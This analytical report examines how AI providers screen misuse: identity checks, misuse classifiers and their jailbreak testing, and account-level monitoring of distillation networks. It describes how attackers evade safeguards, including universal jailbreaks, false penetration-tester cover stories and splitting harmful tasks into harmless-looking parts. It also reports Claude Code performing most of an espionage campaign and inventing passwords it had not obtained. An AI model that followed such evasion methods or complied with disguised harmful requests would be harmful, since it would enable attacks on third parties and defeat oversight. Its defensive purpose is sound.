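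Evaders can also learn which vendors to use. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large vendor but more than 90% of the time with another. If those rates held for every attempt, customers would need an average of almost five attempts per account with the first vendor and about 1.1 with the second. Customers who find a reliable vendor will presumably stay with it, so a failure rate averaged over both vendors would overstate how many attempts they need.

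An average catch rate can mislead even if evaders learn nothing from failed attempts. Suppose a provider catches 99% of accounts opened by clumsy evaders and 81% of those opened by skilled ones, and each group makes half of the attempts. The provider catches 90% overall, which suggests that an evader needs ten attempts on average to get one account through. But clumsy evaders need a hundred, and skilled ones only about five. Reporting the 90% figure would overstate how well the provider deters skilled evaders, the people it has most reason to worry about.

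Sharing an account also reduces each buyer's cost. If one surviving account costs a reseller $200, including failed attempts, and serves 20 buyers, each buyer's share is $10. Okta found a reseller with nearly 900 active users, though it served them through more than one account. A person who steals an account may pay little or nothing to use it, because the provider bills the victim.

The formula also assumes that a customer gains nothing from an account that gets caught. But an account that a provider closes after a week may already have repaid its cost many times over, so a high detection rate does little to deter disguised customers if detection comes late.

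### Payment as a point of pressure

When access is resold, the buyer pays the reseller, and somebody pays the provider unless the reseller is using free credits or stolen access. The provider can see only the payment made to it. Requiring corporate invoicing adds one more thing that resellers have to fake.

Payment companies could disrupt resellers' sales to their customers. Feldman and colleagues report that Chinese resellers take money through WeChat and Alipay, two widely used payment apps. If a payment company dropped a reseller, all of that reseller's customers would find it harder to pay, whereas an AI provider has to find the reseller's accounts one at a time. But an American AI company can't order a Chinese payment company to drop a reseller, and the reseller might find another way to collect payment.

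Kirk describes one such way, in which customers pay in cryptocurrency and receive a key that gives them access to the models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) also reports that cryptocurrency helps this market operate. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. Tracing might help investigators identify a reseller, but it doesn't give the AI provider a way to refuse the customer's payment.

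### What the checks cost honest customers

Honest customers have to hand over sensitive documents to use some features. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. It also says that neither company uses them to train Anthropic's models. Persona may use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer objected that biometric data could be sold if a verification company went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. Contracts and encryption reduce these risks, but customers can't change their biometric data after a theft as they could a password.

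The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and neither company accepts a digital driver's license. Rules against re-entry can block an honest customer who needs two accounts. In another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer who had verified a personal account couldn't verify the business account that needed it. A reply suggested using a different ID or waiting 90 days. According to OpenAI's current page, which lists no waiting period, a person can verify only one account or organization, so a customer in this position may now need a colleague's ID.

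Customers have little power to correct mistakes. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result and it won't give further details about a decision, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company makes no exceptions. One reason for such a policy is that a support team that could grant exceptions would become a target for disguised customers. But OpenAI's process has gone wrong. After what it called a technical issue in verification, the company removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access, apologized, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

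The most serious recent complaints are about nationality. In October 2026, Claude users reported that Anthropic had banned them right after they verified their identity with Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a customer who said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia. He said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban and gave no explanation. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

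One of them published what he said was Anthropic's letter. It said automated systems had found many signals of usage policy violations and staff had reviewed them, but it didn't name a violation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the letter or the claim that nationality alone caused the bans.

Anthropic has said in general terms that it verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Its help page lists reasons why it may ban an account after verification, such as creating the account from an unsupported location. Neither those reasons nor the company's list of supported regions mentions citizenship. As of October 30, Anthropic hadn't publicly responded to the complaints. The June order on foreign nationals doesn't explain the complaints, because it had ended four months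 earlier.

The timing suggests that the passports played some part. They might have triggered the bans directly, or prompted Anthropic to look again at accounts opened in Russia before their owners moved abroad. Some users with Chinese passports passed verification even though Anthropic doesn't support China either, which counts against a blanket rule for citizens of unsupported countries. But people who complain online aren't a fair sample, because Russians who passed had little reason to post. Anthropic could settle much of this by saying whether it treats citizenship as evidence of where a customer is. If it does, it will wrongly exclude many emigrants, while a customer in Moscow can still buy access from a reseller whose account is in someone else's name.

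## Can a classifier recognise a harmful request presented as legitimate work?

A customer who passes an identity check, or rents an account from somebody who did, still has to send requests to the model, and the provider can run each one through a classifier before the customer sees an answer. Classifiers have become good at blocking questions whose answers would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as how to make a nerve agent. They are much less useful when an honest customer and a malicious one want the same answer.

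### From request to refusal

Having a second large model read every conversation would be expensive, so providers run a cheap check on all of them and a better one on any that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The cheap check is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). If *a* stands for the activations at one token, the probe estimates the chance that the exchange is harmful as

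σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A single odd word can produce a high score by accident, so the system uses a running average over recent tokens. The researchers also had to allow for harmful exchanges that open innocently. They trained the probe mainly on the tokens where it was most confident of harm, so that it wasn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score.

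The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, made from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the request and the answer while the main model is still writing. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

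Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage of OpenAI's screening as a fast classifier that decides whether an exchange concerns a topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks the exchange for harm. An honest biologist's requests would therefore routinely go through the second check.

When the final score is too high, the provider can stop the answer, even halfway through a sentence, or give a weaker one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* mentions that Claude Fable 5 "falls back" to an older model, Opus 4.8, for high-risk queries. This still gives an honest customer some help while limiting what a disguised one gets. The provider can also log the exchange and pass it to a human reviewer. Human review is too slow to decide whether a waiting customer gets an answer, so it is more useful for deciding what to do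 about the account.

### What Anthropic measured in 2025

Anthropic introduced this family of classifiers in early 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model use the list to write many example requests and answers, then trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

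The researchers then invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 and setting ten questions about weapons. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

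A programming error caused one tester's apparent success. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but the software around it let through up to 128 more tokens before stopping.

The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. The figures that people usually quote come from a second system, which the researchers trained to block information about chemical weapons and tested automatically:

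- It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.
- It raised the share of real Claude traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.
- It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38% therefore describe different systems, and the paper doesn't show that any one system both withstood that much testing and added so few refusals. The 95% detection rate applies only to the attempts in Anthropic's test. Human attackers adapt, and *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty program eventually found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

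### What changed in 2026

The main weakness of the first-generation classifiers was that they judged requests and answers separately. Attackers found ways to scatter a request through a longer harmless text, or to have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the request. These disguises made the model less capable, so an attacker who relied on its answers would have been wrong much more often. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks was large, however, and Cunningham and colleagues worry that somebody will find one that reduces the model's capability less.

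The researchers responded by building three systems, one after another, that judge the request and answer together. They had testers attack each one, now with eight weapons questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of real requests refused |
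|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that screening now takes less computing. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, so the added computing is no longer much of a reason to leave conversations unscreened.

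The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the evidence for it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system had been no better than the older design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which weakens the comparison further. The protected model and some of the questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Anthropic calls the final figure a "detection rate of 0.005 per thousand queries", but it measures how often testers found a way through, so lower is better.

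Finding the successful attack took 30 of the roughly 1,736 hours of testing. That would deter most amateurs, but it's less than a week's work for a professional. Experts outside the bounty program had broken the version with two classifiers. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. It is about a third lower than the rate for the older design in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which refused about one in 110 of those exchanges.

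A refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests, or 0.05%, is probably negligible for most customers, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. When the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A chemist will therefore run into the filter far more often than somebody planning a holiday. The 0.05% also doesn't measure the detection rate in real use, since nobody knows how many of that month's requests came from people seeking a weapon.

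### Forbidden content and forbidden purpose

All these tests concern content that Anthropic wants to withhold from nearly everyone. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whether the reader is a terrorist or a curious student, so the classifier can block them without identifying who is asking. If it ignores customers' claims about their jobs, pretending to work in a defense laboratory won't help anyone get the instructions. Some real defense scientists will also be refused, but there are few of them, and the provider can deal with them separately.

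Cybersecurity is different because many of its requests are dual-use. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems. These testers look for weaknesses, write programs that exploit them, and check whether anyone notices, as a criminal would.

Better training can't solve this problem for a classifier that sees only the request. Suppose that 1% of the people who send a particular request are malicious, and everyone words it the same way. The best possible classifier will give each request a 1% chance of harm. It can let them all through or block them all, and either way its detection rate on this request will equal its false positive rate. In the earlier example with 10,000 accounts, flagging 80% of the disguised customers would mean flagging 80% of the honest ones as well.

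Customers' explanations don't help much, because they are easy to fake. But a provider can restrict the work itself, so that the classifier judges what is requested instead of why. According to The Hacker News' *US orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 was designed to block single requests about planning an attack, developing exploits or evading defenses. A classifier can recognize exploit development fairly well, whoever is asking. But penetration testers develop exploits as part of their job, so the restriction blocks them too, unless the provider has approved them for a trusted-access program like OpenAI's Daybreak.

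Anthropic had a strong reason to accept that drawback. It had just reported that models of this class can turn a newly published software weakness into a working exploit in hours, or sometimes minutes, instead of weeks. Refusals at least slow down attackers who have no other capable model. But the filter was soon in dispute. Three days after Fable 5's public launch, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic understood the government to believe it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

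### The false security testers

The best-documented case of a harmful purpose presented as legitimate work is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

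The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided each attack into separate technical jobs and gave them to different copies of Claude, which didn't receive the wider plan. Anthropic says that each job looked legitimate when judged alone. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

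Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results, as an honest customer would.

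Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't say what the threshold was or which system flagged it. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at rates of several operations per second. Real security firms also run long automated tests, so volume alone can't have been proof. The range of targets was probably stronger evidence, because few firms would have permission to test banks and government agencies in several countries at once. A reviewer would have to look at many requests together to notice that range.

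Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first request, so how long detection took is unknown. It concedes that the cover story worked for long enough to launch the campaign. After detection, investigators took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as they found them. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but slow compared with the attack. In another example from Anthropic's report, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort it by value to the spies.

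Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers afterwards and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a later analysis, suggests why better classifiers for single requests may not be enough. It compares 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About two thirds had used AI for preparation such as writing malware, and only 6.5% for moving around inside a network they had broken into.

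The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques barely distinguished them. The espionage group used 30. Many attackers whom Anthropic considered a medium risk used a similar number, yet Anthropic's scoring system gave the group the maximum score of 100. The group was dangerous because its software linked one step to the next with little human input. Some of that software ran on the group's own systems, and a classifier reading a single request would have had little chance of recognizing it.

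The sample covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and had enough information to assess, so those with a better cover story may look different.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

The spies split up their work partly to automate it, but splitting a task also defeats a classifier that checks each request separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting tasks helps an attacker and how well a defender can respond in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*.

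The researchers first needed questions that an attacker would have reason to split. Many safety tests are so easy that an attacker could get the answers from a weak model with no safeguards, and wouldn't need to deceive a better one. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept only those that capable models could answer, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. That left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

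When researchers put the biology questions directly to OpenAI's GPT-5, it refused nearly all of them, and they got the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions into parts raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses. Even so, the model's refusals worked quite well against jailbreaks and much less well against splitting, although it still refused about half of the parts. Splitting also has a drawback for the attacker, because it made the results worse on harmless questions that a model would answer directly.

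The researchers then tested whether classifiers could distinguish parts of the forbidden questions from parts of similar biology questions that models normally answer. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

Llama Guard, a free safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of these same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. A real provider would rarely have such good examples, since it wouldn't know in advance how an attacker would split a task.

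A defender does better by judging a customer's history than by judging each request alone. One detector scores every request, keeps the 30 most suspicious from each user, and gives them to a language model to judge together. Keeping the most recent requests instead worked badly, because a user could displace the harmful ones by asking ordinary questions.

An AUC is hard to interpret on its own, so the last two columns of this table convert it into a detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The conversion assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

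| Detector | AUC, single requests | AUC, user's history | Approximate detection rate, single requests | Approximate detection rate, user's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 | 9% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 6% | 21% |

History helped the larger model far more, probably because it is better at working out what a set of requests has in common. But a detector that catches about a fifth of harmful users and stops one honest user in a hundred performs far worse than the weapons classifiers. Every detector in the study still had a significantly higher false positive rate when users mixed their harmful requests with many harmless ones.

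The test was harder than screening ordinary traffic in one way, because the honest users were all asking about similar subjects. Most real customers never ask about dangerous biology, so a detector can dismiss them easily. But harmful users are far rarer in real traffic than in the experiment, so a larger share of the flags would be mistakes. The detectors were also small by current standards. A provider could use a much stronger model for the final judgment, which might help considerably, since the larger of the two models gained more from seeing the history.

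This kind of monitor needs a record of past requests and relies on all the parts coming from one identifiable user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that attackers frequently spread a task over many accounts. A customer could also send the parts to different providers.

### Holding back models until the filters improve

A classifier's misses can do more harm as models improve, because the models give better help with each request that gets through. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying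 the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

News coverage partly confused the release pause with another decision in the same essay, which was to delay the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes that delay mainly to securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improving its alignment. The release pause, by contrast, ends when the misuse classifiers improve.

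The passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers were missing, how often they missed them, or what error rate would be good enough. So outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has found a specific flaw or raised its requirements because the new models are more dangerous. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when it had good reason to want to look responsible. But delaying a product costs money, and a company that thought its filters were already adequate would have little reason to say publicly that they weren't.

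The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to selected customers. This may be sensible for cybersecurity, since a provider can investigate a few hundred organizations and ask what they have permission to test. The classifier would then mostly have to detect when one of those customers, or someone using a stolen login, started using the model for something else.

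## Can account behaviour reveal what single requests hide?

A request that looks harmless on its own can look suspicious once a provider knows that hundreds of other accounts are sending nearly the same one. AI providers therefore also look at what an account does over days or weeks, and whether several accounts are working together. This monitoring has exposed some very large campaigns, but several of them still collected millions of answers.

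### Linking accounts

A provider looks for accounts that belong together by checking what they share. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions payment methods, network addresses, the timing of requests, and the technical data (metadata) sent with each request. Other companies that have seen the same people on their own systems can sometimes confirm a link.

No single clue proves much, because the staff of an honest company may also share a card, an office network and working hours. Several clues together can be much stronger evidence. In an invented example, one account in 1,000 belongs to a coordinated network. Accounts in the network are 20 times as likely as others to share a card with an apparent stranger, and 50 times as likely to send requests in a certain repetitive form. If the two clues are independent, an account with both has about an even chance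 of belonging to the network, since 20 × 50 = 1,000. But colleagues who share a card probably also use the same software, which makes their requests look alike, so treating the clues as independent would overstate the case against them.

Once the provider finds a group of accounts, it can read their requests together. Anthropic's example is an instruction that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. When variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting material to train another model.

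### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic used evidence from account behaviour to accuse three Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. It says they got access through resellers and made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic made the connection |
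|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to see that the accounts were working together. Resellers also helped hide the campaigns. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

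MiniMax's campaign is the only one of the three that Anthropic says it detected while still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers switch to new models too, but a large group of accounts would be unlikely to switch so quickly if they were really unrelated.

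Detecting a campaign while it is active doesn't necessarily mean detecting it early, since MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic says the detection let it follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. This suggests Anthropic either chose not to cut MiniMax off immediately or wasn't able to.

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the allegations, or to requests for comment, when TechInformed published its report. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's conclusions, because they depend on metadata that Anthropic holds. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the matter. It has long supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

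### Alibaba and the larger campaigns

In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger case. It said Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The two periods only partly overlap, so some of the increase is probably new traffic, but some may be older traffic that Anthropic hadn't linked to Alibaba in June.

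Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. For three of the campaigns, it gives enough detail to estimate how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
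| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

Some accounts will have been much busier than these averages. Still, a limit on each account's volume would have done little against Moonshot, because an office worker could easily send six requests a day. Even Alibaba's 860 wouldn't be unusual for a business that has built a product on Claude.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot sold access to its own Kimi models but secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from people doing their ordinary work, so even a perfect reading of a single request wouldn't have revealed Moonshot's purpose.

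When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the company quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind a network and act against all its accounts together. It has also changed Claude so its answers are less useful for training other models.

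Monitoring accounts is less useful when a company gets Claude's answers from someone else. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services, so it didn't need Claude accounts of its own. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own resale service, so that customers would generate the conversations.

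Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation is widespread. On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry called similar accusations by the US government groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Anthropic also considers distillation legitimate in itself, so how common it is doesn't settle whether these companies used fraudulent accounts.

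### How Anthropic found other kinds of misuse

Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides distillation, these include cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report's release to September 10. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they aren't a representative sample even of the customers it caught.

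Anthropic says its own detection systems and investigations found seven of nine influence operations. It found the eighth after a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner group, and the ninth after OpenAI warned it about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's services. The ninth operation was producing political posts in Kenya that looked like spontaneous public opinion.

A blocked request can also start an investigation of the account behind it. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The research was planned for a military research institute. Investigators looked further and found a platform that the classifier alone couldn't have revealed. It gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer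 it.

In other cases, a request classifier had little to block. One Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like an ordinary role-playing product's. Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic often catches through its general checks for account abuse.

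Some operators split a project over many conversations. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding what the software was for and dividing the work so that no one session showed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed.

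### How long misuse lasted

Anthropic seldom gives both the date of the first forbidden request and the date of the ban, so readers cannot calculate a typical time to detection from its report. The periods it does report mostly lasted weeks. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks. A French-speaking political hacker, whom Anthropic tracked in the spring of 2026, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although Anthropic's filters had confined that work to its weaker models.

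A few weeks is a long time compared with the attacks. In one break-in, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.

Anthropic stopped some operations much earlier in their development. It banned a company that was building a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf while the tool was still a pilot. It also says it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of fake news sites "early", before the network had built a real audience. By then, Claude had already written a lot for the agency, which had published at least 8,913 articles.

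Bans can also come too late to stop a finished product. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The software runs on the service's own computers with a different AI model, so closing the account stopped further development but left the system working.

Banned operators can also return quickly. The operator of the platform for life-science researchers regained access within days of the May ban, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic had shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, and had worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic.

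### What other companies can see

Sharing information helps because disguised customers often use several AI providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short suggested replies. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, used a rival provider's model to solve cybersecurity problems and Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each provider saw only part of the operation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of its stronger safeguards and switched to models it considered less protected. Safeguards that deter a customer at one company can therefore shift the problem to another, unless the first company warns the second.

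OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) similarly notes that malicious actors seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. In one job-scam case, OpenAI banned the accounts, gave identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to stop the users from returning.

Google can sometimes start with the victim of an attack. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Google says it found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Evidence from a break-in can expose misuse that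 looked harmless to the AI provider, but it usually arrives after an attack.

The companies count different things, which makes their results hard to compare:

- OpenAI (2025) counted networks, reporting more than 40 that it had disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025.
- Anthropic counts exchanges and accounts for its distillation cases, and describes most other operations individually.
- Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models. Particle.news' *Google Blocks Large-Scale Gemini Cloning Attempts as Report Details State-Backed Abuse* gives a figure of more than 100,000 prompts for one campaign.

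Google's figure is far smaller than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Claude may have been a more attractive target, or Anthropic may have linked more of the traffic it received, but the published totals don't show which.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, are the closest thing to a systematic sample of caught customers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports how the risk these accounts posed changed over that year.

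Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat posed by the person, the help Claude gave, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

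Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share of caught accounts. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, so 100 of the 300 caught accounts (33%) are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk group but catches 25% of the higher-risk group. The higher-risk share of caught accounts rises to 250 of 450 (56%), even though the attackers haven't changed.

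These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did improve its cybersecurity classifiers during the second half of the study, after it discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025. The risk scores also depend partly on its classifiers. However, Guru and colleagues found that attackers' requests for help with finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while those for phishing fell by 8.6%. This shift in the kind of help attackers wanted fits their explanation, but it comes from the same caught accounts and could reflect the same change in detection.

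Like Anthropic's other reports on caught customers, the study can't provide a detection rate. The 832 accounts would look the same whether Anthropic had caught 80% of such accounts and missed 208, or caught 10% and missed 7,488.

Two providers could roughly estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing lists of the ones they found. Suppose one found 40 campaigns that used both companies' models, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The first provider found 12 of the second's 30, so it may be catching about 40% of such campaigns. This estimate would probably be too high, because clumsy campaigns are easier for both companies to find. The providers would also have to leave out tips like OpenAI's warning about Kenya, since a tip puts a campaign on both lists without both companies finding it independently.

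### The costs of watching accounts

The records a provider keeps to judge behavior over time can reveal a lot. Anthropic's investigators learned that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, and that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. These details helped identify the group, but an honest customer's conversations could reveal just as much.

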